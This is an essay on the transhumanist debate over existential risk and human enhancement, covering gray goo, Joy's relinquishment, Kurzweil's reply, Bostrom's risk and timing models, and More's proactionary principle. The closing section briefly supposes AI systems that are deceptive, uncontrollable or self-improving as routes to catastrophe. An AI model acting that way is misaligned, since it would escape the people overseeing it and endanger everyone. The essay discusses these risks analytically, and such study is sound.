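# Should Transhumanists Put Existential Risk Reduction Ahead of Advocating Human Enhancement?

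## Transhumanism and the first arguments over technological catastrophe

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise health, lifespan, intellect or mood beyond the normal human range. A treatment that kept people healthy to 200 would count as enhancement, but spectacles do not, because they only bring a short-sighted person up to ordinary vision. A posthuman is a being with capacities far beyond those of humans today, and many transhumanists hope that they or their descendants will be able to become one. Many also expect a Singularity, a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than humans begin to improve themselves rapidly.

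Around 2000 the transhumanist movement was small, and its members did much of their arguing on e-mail lists. The Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in California in the early 1990s, was its optimistic and largely libertarian wing. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which was broader and more academic. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000, worked on superhuman AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in 2024, studied existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.

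Over the next decade members of these groups disagreed about whether to work mainly on promoting enhancement or on preventing the catastrophes that powerful new technologies might cause. The two aims draw on the same money and the same few capable people, and they call for different public messages. An organisation that promises that a new technology will end disease will find it awkward to add that the technology may destroy life on Earth, and the warning helps opponents who want a ban. The sharpest conflict is over speed. People who hope to live to benefit from a cure for ageing want research to go quickly, while those who fear what the same research makes possible may want parts of it to slow down or stop.

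Still, extinction would end enhancement too. Better vaccines lengthen lives and also protect against engineered plagues, and people with better memory and judgement might handle dangerous inventions more wisely, though they might also invent them sooner. How much enhancement conflicts with reducing existential risk therefore depends on the technology. Transhumanists first argued about the dangers of a technology that had seemed able to provide nearly everything they wanted.

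### Nanotechnology and gray goo

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build things atom by atom with programmable machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described microscopic "assemblers" that could make almost any product cheaply and repair almost any damage to the body. One assembler is far too small to make anything useful, so Drexler supposed that assemblers would first copy themselves. About seventy doublings would turn one assembler into tonnes of them.

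The same arithmetic creates the danger. A machine that could copy itself outdoors, using plants and animals as raw material, might not stop. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem.

Drexler and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for the technology, and people around it had been discussing safety rules for more than a decade before the Singularity Institute opened. In February 1999, Foresight held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write the rules down. Drexler attended, as did Greg Burch, an officer of the Extropy Institute. In the June 2000 version of the rules, Foresight asked developers never to build a machine that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It asked designers to make each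 machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. It also asked them to encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint, keeping the machines from evolving. Foresight also wanted termination dates, audit trails, and limits on who could obtain the means of development, but not on who could buy the harmless products.

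All of this was voluntary, modeled on the rules that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed without any legal duty. The workshop group declined to endorse a treaty, reasoning that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. The analogy with recombinant DNA has a weakness, because the biologists were regulating experiments they could already perform, while nobody could build the machines that Foresight's rules covered. Nobody has therefore found out whether developers would comply.

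How fast could gray goo spread, and could anyone stop it? Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, replaced adjectives with numbers. The smallest machine able to live off arbitrary living matter, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated, would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If a population grows exponentially from mass M₀ with a characteristic time τ, it reaches mass M after a time

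t = τ ln(M / M₀).

Freitas set M₀ at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, the mass of a single machine, and M at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass that the carbon in all living things would supply. The logarithm is then about 76, so the machines would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the world from one starting point, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them at many sites.

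Heat is much harder to get round. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of new machine dissipates about 100 megajoules. In the last doubling the machines consume half the biosphere at once, and if they did so in twelve days the average temperature at the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. Goo that warmed the planet by only about 4°C, which Freitas took as the threshold for immediate detection, would need some 20 months. Fast goo therefore gives itself away by its heat, and slow goo leaves time for a defence. (The sociologist James Hughes later credited Freitas with an estimate of "about one week", in Hughes (2007), *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*; Freitas's conclusions contain no such figure.)

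The reassurance depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Freitas acknowledged that Drexler thought a figure a thousand times lower was possible in theory, though no known design came close. At that lower figure, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also doubted that all the heat would constrain the goo as Freitas assumed.

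On the Extropians' e-mail list, the argument turned to defence against gray goo. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for hard numbers but objected that the protective system would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the goo could be crude. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who was then starting the Singularity Institute, agreed with Finney in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone had such a system ready. Bradbury (2000), replying in the same thread, disagreed strongly, arguing that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots.

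Bradbury had a good answer about detection, but Finney's complaint was about what happens after detection. One of Freitas's scenarios supports Finney. Airborne goo living on sunlight and carbon dioxide would go from dimming the sun by 1% to blotting it out in about three and a half hours, while the proposed remedy, a planet-wide net carried by defensive nanorobots, would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. Freitas noted that the goo's growth would slow once it had shaded itself, leaving another 72 days before it used up the carbon in the air, and that good dust monitors might give earlier warning. But the net would have to exist already. Freitas therefore recommended satellite surveillance and a long research programme on defences, and went further than Foresight by calling for an immediate international moratorium on building foraging artificial replicators in hardware.

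### From accidents to arms races

Freitas also thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, since they would be hard to design even on purpose. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, based their case on that point. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory can contain many small specialised tools, fixed in place, and can even make another factory, though no part of it could survive outside. Jacobstein (2006) repeated the argument in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later draft of Foresight's rules, writing that a machine pulled out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

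Phoenix and Treder worried more about what people would choose to make. A state with cheap, fast, precise manufacturing could quickly design and stockpile new weapons. Its rivals could not be sure what weapons it would have next month, and each side would have a reason to strike first. Terrorists and criminals might also get hold of the same factories. Jacobstein likewise saw the main risk in the products, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons, and added that a determined group might deliberately build free-living replicators, though with considerable difficulty.

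This made the conflict with enhancement harder to avoid. If the danger is an accident, engineers can design safeguards against it and keep pursuing the medical benefits at full speed. But safeguards such as encrypted blueprints and artificial vitamins do nothing about an arms race, because the people building the weapons do not want to follow the rules. In an arms race, faster general progress in manufacturing may itself be the problem.

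The forecasts behind these arguments were wrong about timing. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and in 2006 Jacobstein allowed that productive nanosystems might take more than a decade. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020. In the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* (2023), the organisation's president was still inviting partners to cooperate on "long-term goals" in molecular machines, and by then Foresight had also expanded into longevity, neurotechnology and space. The delay weakens any argument someone might have made in 2000 for holding back enhancement research in the near term because of nanotechnology. It does not refute Freitas's arithmetic or the arms-race argument, which are conditional on somebody building the machines.

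### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His anxiety began in 1998 after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to gain near immortality by merging with machines. In April 2000, his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the worry about replicators to a large public and extended it from nanotechnology to genetic engineering and robotics. The article also helped prompt Freitas's calculation.

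Joy's argument starts with the observation that one self-replicating machine or organism can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the computer networks he had worked on for 25 years, runaway copying could at worst take down a network, but runaway copying of organisms or nanomachines would do damage in the physical world.

Joy expected that individuals and small groups would be able to cause such damage. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies, which companies were developing for profit, would need neither rare materials nor large-scale activity, and Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

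Joy thought people could neither escape the danger nor defend themselves against it. He argued that colonising space would leave most of humanity behind, and that the colonists would probably take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt replicators. Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that shields against any of the three technologies would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

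For Joy, that left relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies judged too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections modelled on biological arms control, but on an unprecedented scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report others who did it. He conceded that this would strain privacy and commercial secrecy. He applied his conclusion to the transhumanist programme, writing that people should not pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction".

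If knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, and if ideas can be freely copied once released, as Joy also said, then a prohibition has to be almost perfect. The case for relinquishment is therefore strongest where enforcement is least likely to work. Joy's main precedent is also weaker than he allowed. He cited the United States giving up biological weapons and the 1972 convention that followed, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the convention, as Hughes pointed out in arguing for international regulation instead of bans.

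### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil acknowledged the danger but rejected the remedy. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", modest odds from someone known for optimism. But Kurzweil told a symposium that the only way to forgo technology in general would be a totalitarian system that itself used technology to stop everyone else from having any. *Suggested Solutions*, a Stanford University student project page, quotes these remarks.

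He set out the fuller reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Giving up whole fields, he argued, would forfeit cures for diseases people already have. It would also fail, because the work would continue underground. The least responsible people would become the experts, and those trying to build defences would lack the tools. Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, meaning narrow limits on particular dangerous things, such as Foresight's rule against replicators that can survive in nature. He also wanted heavy spending on defence. His model was the defence against computer viruses, which has mostly kept pace even though viruses replicate and keep getting more sophisticated.

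Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, made the same argument about nanotechnology, claiming that an attempt to block research would fail and would slow the responsible groups most. The computer analogy is not very comforting, though, because defenders against software viruses learn from thousands of successful attacks, and Joy argued that with self-replicating weapons there might be no second attempt. The two men mainly disagreed over whether defence can stay ahead of attack, and neither had evidence that settled the question for machines that did not exist.

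Kurzweil and Joy did agree about viruses, for which the technology already existed. In October 2005 scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and the US government placed it in a public database. In a *New York Times* article, "Recipe for Destruction", Kurzweil and Joy called this extremely foolish. They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and that someone with the data could make the virus more easily than someone with a bomb design could make a bomb. They asked for international agreements to limit such publication and for a defensive programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The US government's biosecurity advisers had supported publication, judging that the benefit to influenza research outweighed the risk of misuse. Informed people therefore disagreed even about restricting a single genome, and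 the sequence stayed public.

### The Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation tried to put the Kurzweil position into practice. Eric Klien founded it in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to protect humanity from existential risks. Klien came from transhumanist circles. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board*, he had been a cryonicist since 1989 (cryonicists arrange to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of later revival) and had earlier planned a floating city in the Caribbean. The foundation reasoned that slowing dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, so it would speed up defensive ones and support relinquishment where that could work, for instance by opposing the publication of instructions for making dangerous viruses.

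In August 2006 the Lifeboat Foundation launched four programmes, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and announced 11 more. According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), the plans extended to an AntimatterShield. BioShield, the most defensible item on the list, proposed a $100 billion programme against biological weapons, and the foundation said that Joy, Kurzweil and the US senator Bill Frist backed it. Maurer's *BioShield*, written with the foundation's scientific advisers, quotes Kurzweil as calling an engineered virus an existential threat "now", when gray goo was still hypothetical.

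The foundation claims more than 3,000 advisory board members, including five Nobel laureates, and Kurzweil, Bostrom and More have all been listed on its boards. Membership is weak evidence of support, however, because Klien sent out invitations by e-mail and joining took little effort. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson declined an invitation in 2005. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) told Klien that he thought the risk of gray goo was small and that climate change and nuclear proliferation were more pressing. He also objected that nobody can say with confidence which precautions against such remote events would help, and that some might make a catastrophe more likely, an objection that applies to far more than this foundation.

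Klien saw the foundation quite differently from his transhumanist advisers. In a 2007 blog post he wrote that its mission statement began with the encouragement of science as part of "a Trojan Horse meme". He wanted to save at least some people from what he called the "Religion of Science", which he believed no civilisation had yet survived.

There is little sign that the shields ever got beyond proposals. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) conceded that orbiting laser platforms would have to wait and set the more modest goal of paying for a study by Freitas. He had preliminary evidence that building diamond structures atom by atom might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures for gray goo to work at all. A proposal, apparently for this study, requested $10,000 from the foundation for one year and $20,000 for the next. The study would have been worth the money,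 since a firm result could have ruled out one catastrophe. By 2011 the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 and had spent most of it on conferences and publications. It has also published books and given an annual award. Sonia Arrison, a writer on its advisory board, described it in 2010 as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

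## Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first, and the cost of delay

The Lifeboat Foundation assumed that preventing such catastrophes deserved the money it was asking for. Nick Bostrom had already tried to show why, in an argument he presented at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, a year after Joy's essay. When he announced the draft in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he explained that he wanted to find the pitfalls so that people could plan around them, not to dwell on doom.

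In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who recovers. A genocide destroys a people but not the species. An existential risk threatens everyone with a disaster from which humanity would not recover. The term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so he divided these disasters into four classes.

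A bang is a sudden accident or attack that kills everyone. In a crunch, people survive but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman, perhaps because civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal and metal, or because a world government freezes technology. In a shriek, posthumans arise, but only in a narrow and undesirable form. For example, the first mind copied into a computer might make itself far more intelligent and then stop everyone else from doing the same. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever made it worth having, as when competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on play.

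Bostrom thought bangs were much more likely than crunches. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus and accidental gray goo. He offered the ranking only to start a discussion, and its first entry looks weak now that a quarter of a century has passed without anyone building a molecular assembler.

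*Existential Risks* puts such disasters ahead of the smaller ones that actually happen partly because nobody gets to learn from extinction. People have learned to handle epidemics and unsafe cars by suffering from them and then improving their defences, but they must build defences against extinction before they have seen any damage. They will tend to invest too little in this kind of safety, because it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. He thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on these risks but very little difference to world peace. This may be the paper's most practical point for a small movement deciding where to put its effort.

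Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This was a personal judgement that he did not calculate from the risks on his list, and he gave no date for it. His case does not depend on the chance being that high, since he held that even 1% would justify serious attention given the stakes.

This led him to a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He did not intend it as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims. It also differs from the cautious-sounding rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction, so every option has the same worst case, and people who followed that rule might as well enjoy themselves now.

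### How much enhancement the case already contains

Maxipok cannot be advice to shelve enhancement, because under Bostrom's definition humanity suffers an existential disaster, of a type he called a crunch, if people live on forever much as they are now. He listed "technological arrest" among the crunches and wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. The kind of relinquishment Joy proposed would therefore itself be an existential disaster if it covered enough technologies and never ended.

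His alternative was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines come before engineered viruses. He wanted to pursue intelligence augmentation "as vigorously as possible", along with information technology and surveillance, because smarter people should handle every other danger better. He also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought people would have to face its risks eventually and it would help with the other risks. In a note he conceded that greater intelligence would also help evil people.

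So in 2002 Bostrom was ranking enhancements by their effect on existential risk, not putting them all second. Greater intelligence ranks high. Longer life is not on his list of protective technologies, and it is where the aims of reducing risk and enhancing humans conflict most.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk builds one group's hopes into the study of danger. They point out that if people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom would have to class that future as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree, and cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures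 are good.

They are right about the definition, and maxipok makes the difficulty worse. Because it divides outcomes only into okay and not okay, it gives no reason to prefer the quiet billion years to extinction. But the objection matters less for Bostrom's practical advice. He thought crunches too unlikely to "play a dominant role" in planning, and someone who cares nothing for posthumanity still has good reason to fear nuclear war and engineered viruses, even if that person has no reason to keep posthumanity possible.

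### Safety, speed and 150,000 deaths a day

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) named the exploration of posthuman life as the core transhumanist value and gave three conditions for achieving it: global security, technological progress and wide access. He called global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the project, because extinction would make that exploration impossible. In discussing access, he observed that 150,000 people die every day without having had any chance to become posthuman. He concluded that, other things being equal, the technology should come as quickly as possible, preferably within the lifetimes of people now living. He called anti-ageing medicine a key priority.

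The words "other things being equal" keep Bostrom's position consistent, because safety comes first and speed matters only where it doesn't reduce safety. But his reason for speed is hard to treat as secondary. He imagined someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar people. He argued that this would be wrong because human beings are not disposable, and that for the same reason it would not be good enough for posthumans simply to replace the existing population. If so, a safe, slow path that delivers a splendid future to other people has failed everyone who died along the way. It is not obvious why a slightly lower risk should always outweigh their claims.

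In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) addressed utilitarians who count every possible happy life equally. He first estimated how many potential lives are lost when space colonisation is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, the stars could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Even if the stars supported only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would exceed 10¹³ lives a second.

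That looks like an argument for the greatest possible haste, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. He gave only the result, though the algebra is short. Suppose the future could last T years, each worth about the same, and the chance of reaching it is P. A delay of d years that raises the chance to P + Δ is worthwhile if

(P + Δ)(T − d) > PT, or equivalently d < TΔ / (P + Δ).

Galaxies last billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the acceptable delay is at least 10 million years, because P + Δ cannot exceed 1. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the acceptable delay is nearly 20 million years. People could realistically cause delays of only years or decades, so almost any effect on risk outweighs them. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

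The conclusion requires that value adds up across people, however many there already are, that people discount the future little or not at all, and that people who might never exist count as much as people who do. The last requirement fails on a person-affecting view, where only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matters. On that view, creating additional happy people is no gain, and extinction is bad only because of what it takes from the people it kills.

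Bostrom considered two possibilities. If nobody now alive will survive long enough to share in the cosmic future, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life. That is terrible but comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without outranking everything else. The other possibility is that some people now alive will survive to enjoy immensely long and rich lives. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to give this a probability below about 1%, and such lives would be so valuable that even a small chance of them could dominate the calculation. People could miss those lives through a catastrophe, or by dying of old age before a cure arrives. Someone with this view has to weigh the two dangers against each other, and Bostrom wrote that the view should lead her to emphasise speed.

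Bostrom had noticed the problem earlier, when he discussed shrieks. He allowed that a desirable posthuman world might have to include as many as possible of the people alive today. If so, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, unless life extension or cryonics saved those people, and the 150,000 daily deaths would be part of a disaster already under way. Maxipok itself would then be a reason for haste. Bostrom called this a "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is good, and declined to resolve it.

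### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the computing entrepreneur James Martin paid to set up, gave Bostrom an academic base for both subjects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The institute lists *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and *Human Enhancement* (2009) among its books, and Bostrom co-edited both.

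By 2010, according to Sandberg, the institute was winding down its enhancement work because the likely impact over the coming years seemed minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes how the institute also brought ideas from the Extropians' circle into universities, partly through Bostrom's joint work with Yudkowsky. When it closed, the institute cited "administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty. The group had begun with enhancement and moved its effort to risk. Sandberg attributes this move to a judgement about where a few researchers could achieve most, and reports no change in the group's view of enhancement itself.

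### The 2026 model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail. Its result depends mainly on life extension, because he expects superintelligence to find therapies that reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, whereas other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. The patient is also at risk without the operation, as humanity is now, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

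In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, either everyone dies at once or everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that everyone dies, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

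The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and raised people's expected remaining years from 40 to only 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Few people think the choice is between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next supposed that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies annually. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of what remains each year, his formula gives a best launch date nearly nine years away, when the risk would still be 32%. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, so the best date is now. If it removes half each year, the best date is about four years away. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and research progresses at a moderate pace.

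On the 2026 assumptions, raising the chance of success from 90% to 91% is worth about five and a half months of waiting. In the 2003 calculation for standard utilitarians in *Astronomical Waste*, the same improvement is worth about 11 million years. The figures can differ this much even when the technology and the danger are the same, because the two calculations count different people's lives.

Bostrom then added complications. Giving less weight to later years of life usually favours waiting, while prioritising the old, the sick and the poor favours haste, since they have less to lose and less time. The timing of a pause also matters, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test the system itself, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems. A month's pause during that fast period improves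 safety more than a month's pause earlier. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then holding back full deployment, often for some months or a few years.

Bostrom finds that if anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence, people would have less reason to rush the development of superintelligence. If everyone became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, fifty more years of safety research would expose existing people to a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. This matters to the older debate over enhancement because life extension, which was missing from his 2002 list of protective technologies, would make delay less harmful on the person-affecting view. The effect is smaller in his fuller models, where most of the safety gains come early and people discount the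 future.

Bostrom deliberately set aside future generations and what he calls arcane matters, such as simulations and the moral status of digital minds. He also declined to recommend a policy. He noted that nobody controls the launch date, and that a badly handled pause might push the work underground, as Kurzweil had warned Joy, or into the military, or might become a permanent ban.

### Replies to the model

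The paper infuriated the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström expects readers to conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one moral view. He faults Bostrom for publishing that analysis now and leaving the discussion of future generations to a later paper that may never appear.

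Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Many of them care about people not yet born. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The objection about consent would hold even if every number in the model were right, just as a patient may refuse an operation that would lengthen his life.

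Bostrom answered some similar criticisms from people who commented on the paper online. One was that the person-affecting view is a monstrous basis for public decisions. He replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more plausible mixed view. He also thinks governments in practice act more in line with it than with equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

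Another commenter pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as the certain killing of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy rises if the risk is below 97%, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to proceed. Both replies are fair, but the comparison is still damaging because the lottery would leave survivors to carry on, and the model gives no weight to that.

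Even a little concern for future generations considerably weakens the case for speed, without requiring anyone to accept the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*. One commenter suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could then wait almost 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would drop from 32% to about 16%.

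Other commenters asked why Bostrom had said so little about cryonics and ordinary longevity research, either of which might save people now alive without the gamble on superintelligence. He agreed that progress in either would make it best to wait longer before building superintelligence. But he thought cryonics faced formidable social obstacles, and progress against ageing had so far been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which gave him another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

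## The case for keeping enhancement central: Max More, James Hughes and the World Transhumanist Association

Max More had objected to the harm that delay does to people long before Bostrom modelled it. His proactionary principle, a rule for public decisions about new technology, came out of an Extropy Institute summit in February 2004. More meant it to replace the precautionary principle, under which, as he reads it, regulators block an innovation until someone proves it safe. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), a later version, he argues that the precautionary principle is strongly biased towards the status quo at a time when people need new technology to feed billions more, fight new pathogens and relieve the damage of ageing.

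### The proactionary principle

In November 2005 More (2005) sent a ten-clause draft of *The Proactionary Principle* to the Extropians' e-mail list. The draft puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under the principle, decision makers must count what people lose through a restriction, including missed opportunities, as fully as the direct effects of the technology. They should judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and consider restrictions only where the possible harm is severe and significantly probable. If the technology also brings benefits, they should discount the harm by how far people can adapt to it.

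More also told decision makers to put immediate threats ahead of distant ones, known and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, more certain threats ahead of less certain ones, and irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones. The ranking in the Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* of July 2005 did not include the preference for proven over hypothetical threats, but by 2007 that preference had its own clause, called "triage". In a post on the economics website Econlib (2007), a writer who had already defended "blanket skepticism" about impending disasters picked out that clause as one of the best.

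More gives priority to threats that are certain and to threats that are irreversible, but these preferences conflict when the threat is human extinction. Extinction is about as uncertain as a threat can be, since it has never happened to humans, and nothing is more irreversible. Suppose a new technology has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, while a known pollutant is certain to kill 100,000. The expected number of deaths from the technology is eight million, 80 times as many as from the pollutant. Someone maximising expected value would deal with the technology first, while someone putting proven threats first would deal with the pollutant. More includes both rules in his draft but does not explain which takes priority.

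Yudkowsky (2005) replied to *The Proactionary Principle* on the list the same day. He thought More was right about medicines. Humanity survives 55 million deaths every year, so it can accept a drug that occasionally kills a few thousand people if the drug saves more. He wrote that the precautionary principle kills many more people, "but silently". On extinction, however, he compared the human species to a person who does not age but will eventually die in an accident. With a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Yudkowsky called More's principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt" and concluded that the period of danger has to be short.

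He also doubted that the careful procedures in More's draft would help much. He argued that people can always carry out a risk analysis, because they only have to put numbers on their ignorance, but this doesn't guarantee that they will know enough to survive. He had learned this from writing such an analysis himself.

More could repair the principle by ranking irreversible harm to everyone above all the other criteria. The burden of proof would also have to shift for the few technologies that might cause such harm, which would bring the principle much closer to the one he wanted to replace. He could still demand that people count the harm done by restrictions. Someone who cared only about extinction should accept that demand, because a ban on virus research might prevent an engineered plague but might instead prevent the vaccine against one.

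### Fuller's objection to Bostrom

The sociologist Steve Fuller went further than More. He co-wrote a 2014 book arguing that politics will divide between "Up" people, who are proactionary, and "Down" people, who are precautionary and environmentally minded. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

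Fuller thinks that the death of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the death of everyone, and that severe disruption lets people pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block. His model is Herman Kahn, the American strategist who planned for life after nuclear war. Fuller credits such planning with encouraging disability-friendly buildings and the thrift of the ecology movement, and traces the internet partly to the US military wanting to keep scientists in touch during an attack. He advises imagining that some catastrophes have already happened and redesigning the world so that people can carry on.

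That is good advice about disasters that leave survivors, and food reserves or spare communication networks might even keep a large disaster from becoming unrecoverable. But it does not answer Bostrom, who was writing about disasters from which there is no recovery. Fuller's examples come from a nuclear war that never happened, and he admits at the end that people who die in such a transition may not see it as favorably as the survivors do. More counts catastrophe as a harm, and his principle does not require him to agree with Fuller here.

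### More on artificial intelligence

In his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, More applied the principle to AI. He borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold, the total risk is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.4% if each is 50%.

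In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) argued that the risks add up because there are many routes to disaster. An AI might have a design flaw, be hacked, or interact with other AIs in ways nobody foresaw. Ten independent routes with a 2% risk each would give a total risk of about 18%. The two calculations are compatible, since each route can have its own list of conditions. But multiplying the probabilities of those conditions is valid only if each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, an AI that can deceive people and improve itself is more likely to be uncontrollable than an AI that can do neither.

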